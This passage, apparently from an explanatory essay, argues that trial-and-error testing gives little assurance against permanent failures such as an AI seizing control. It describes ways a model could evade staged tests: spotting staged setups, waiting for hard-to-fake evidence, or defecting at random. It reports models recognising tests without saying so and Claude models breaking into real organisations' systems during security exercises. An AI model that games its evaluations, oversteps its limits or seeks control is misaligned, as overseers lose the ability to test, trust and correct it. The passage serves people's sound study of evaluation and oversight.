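Those who doubt that trial and error is enough worry most about permanent failures, such as an AI system taking control of a society and preventing anyone from taking it back. Developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to do this, so they have to stage one, and the model may recognise the deception. It could also wait for hard-to-fake evidence that an opportunity is real, such as a technology that did not exist when it was trained. Or it could act at random on only a few of its apparent opportunities. At a rate of one in 50, it would have a 67 percent chance of passing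 20 staged tests. Even if the testers catch it and train it further, it may only learn to recognise tests better.

Models seem to recognise some tests without saying so. The Transformer Circuits researchers looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity during 16 evaluations. In ten, they found signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

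Developers can safely measure how well a model distinguishes staged situations from real ones. When the Transformer Circuits researchers made test questions more realistic, signs that the model recognized a test usually became less common. Greater realism makes staged tests more trustworthy, but the result does not show that a model would be fooled by a staged chance to seize power.

Trial and error therefore works well for failures that developers can notice and recover from, such as an answer in the wrong language. It offers much less assurance about a failure that would prevent further trials. Rehearsals can also cause harm, as when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's security exercises.
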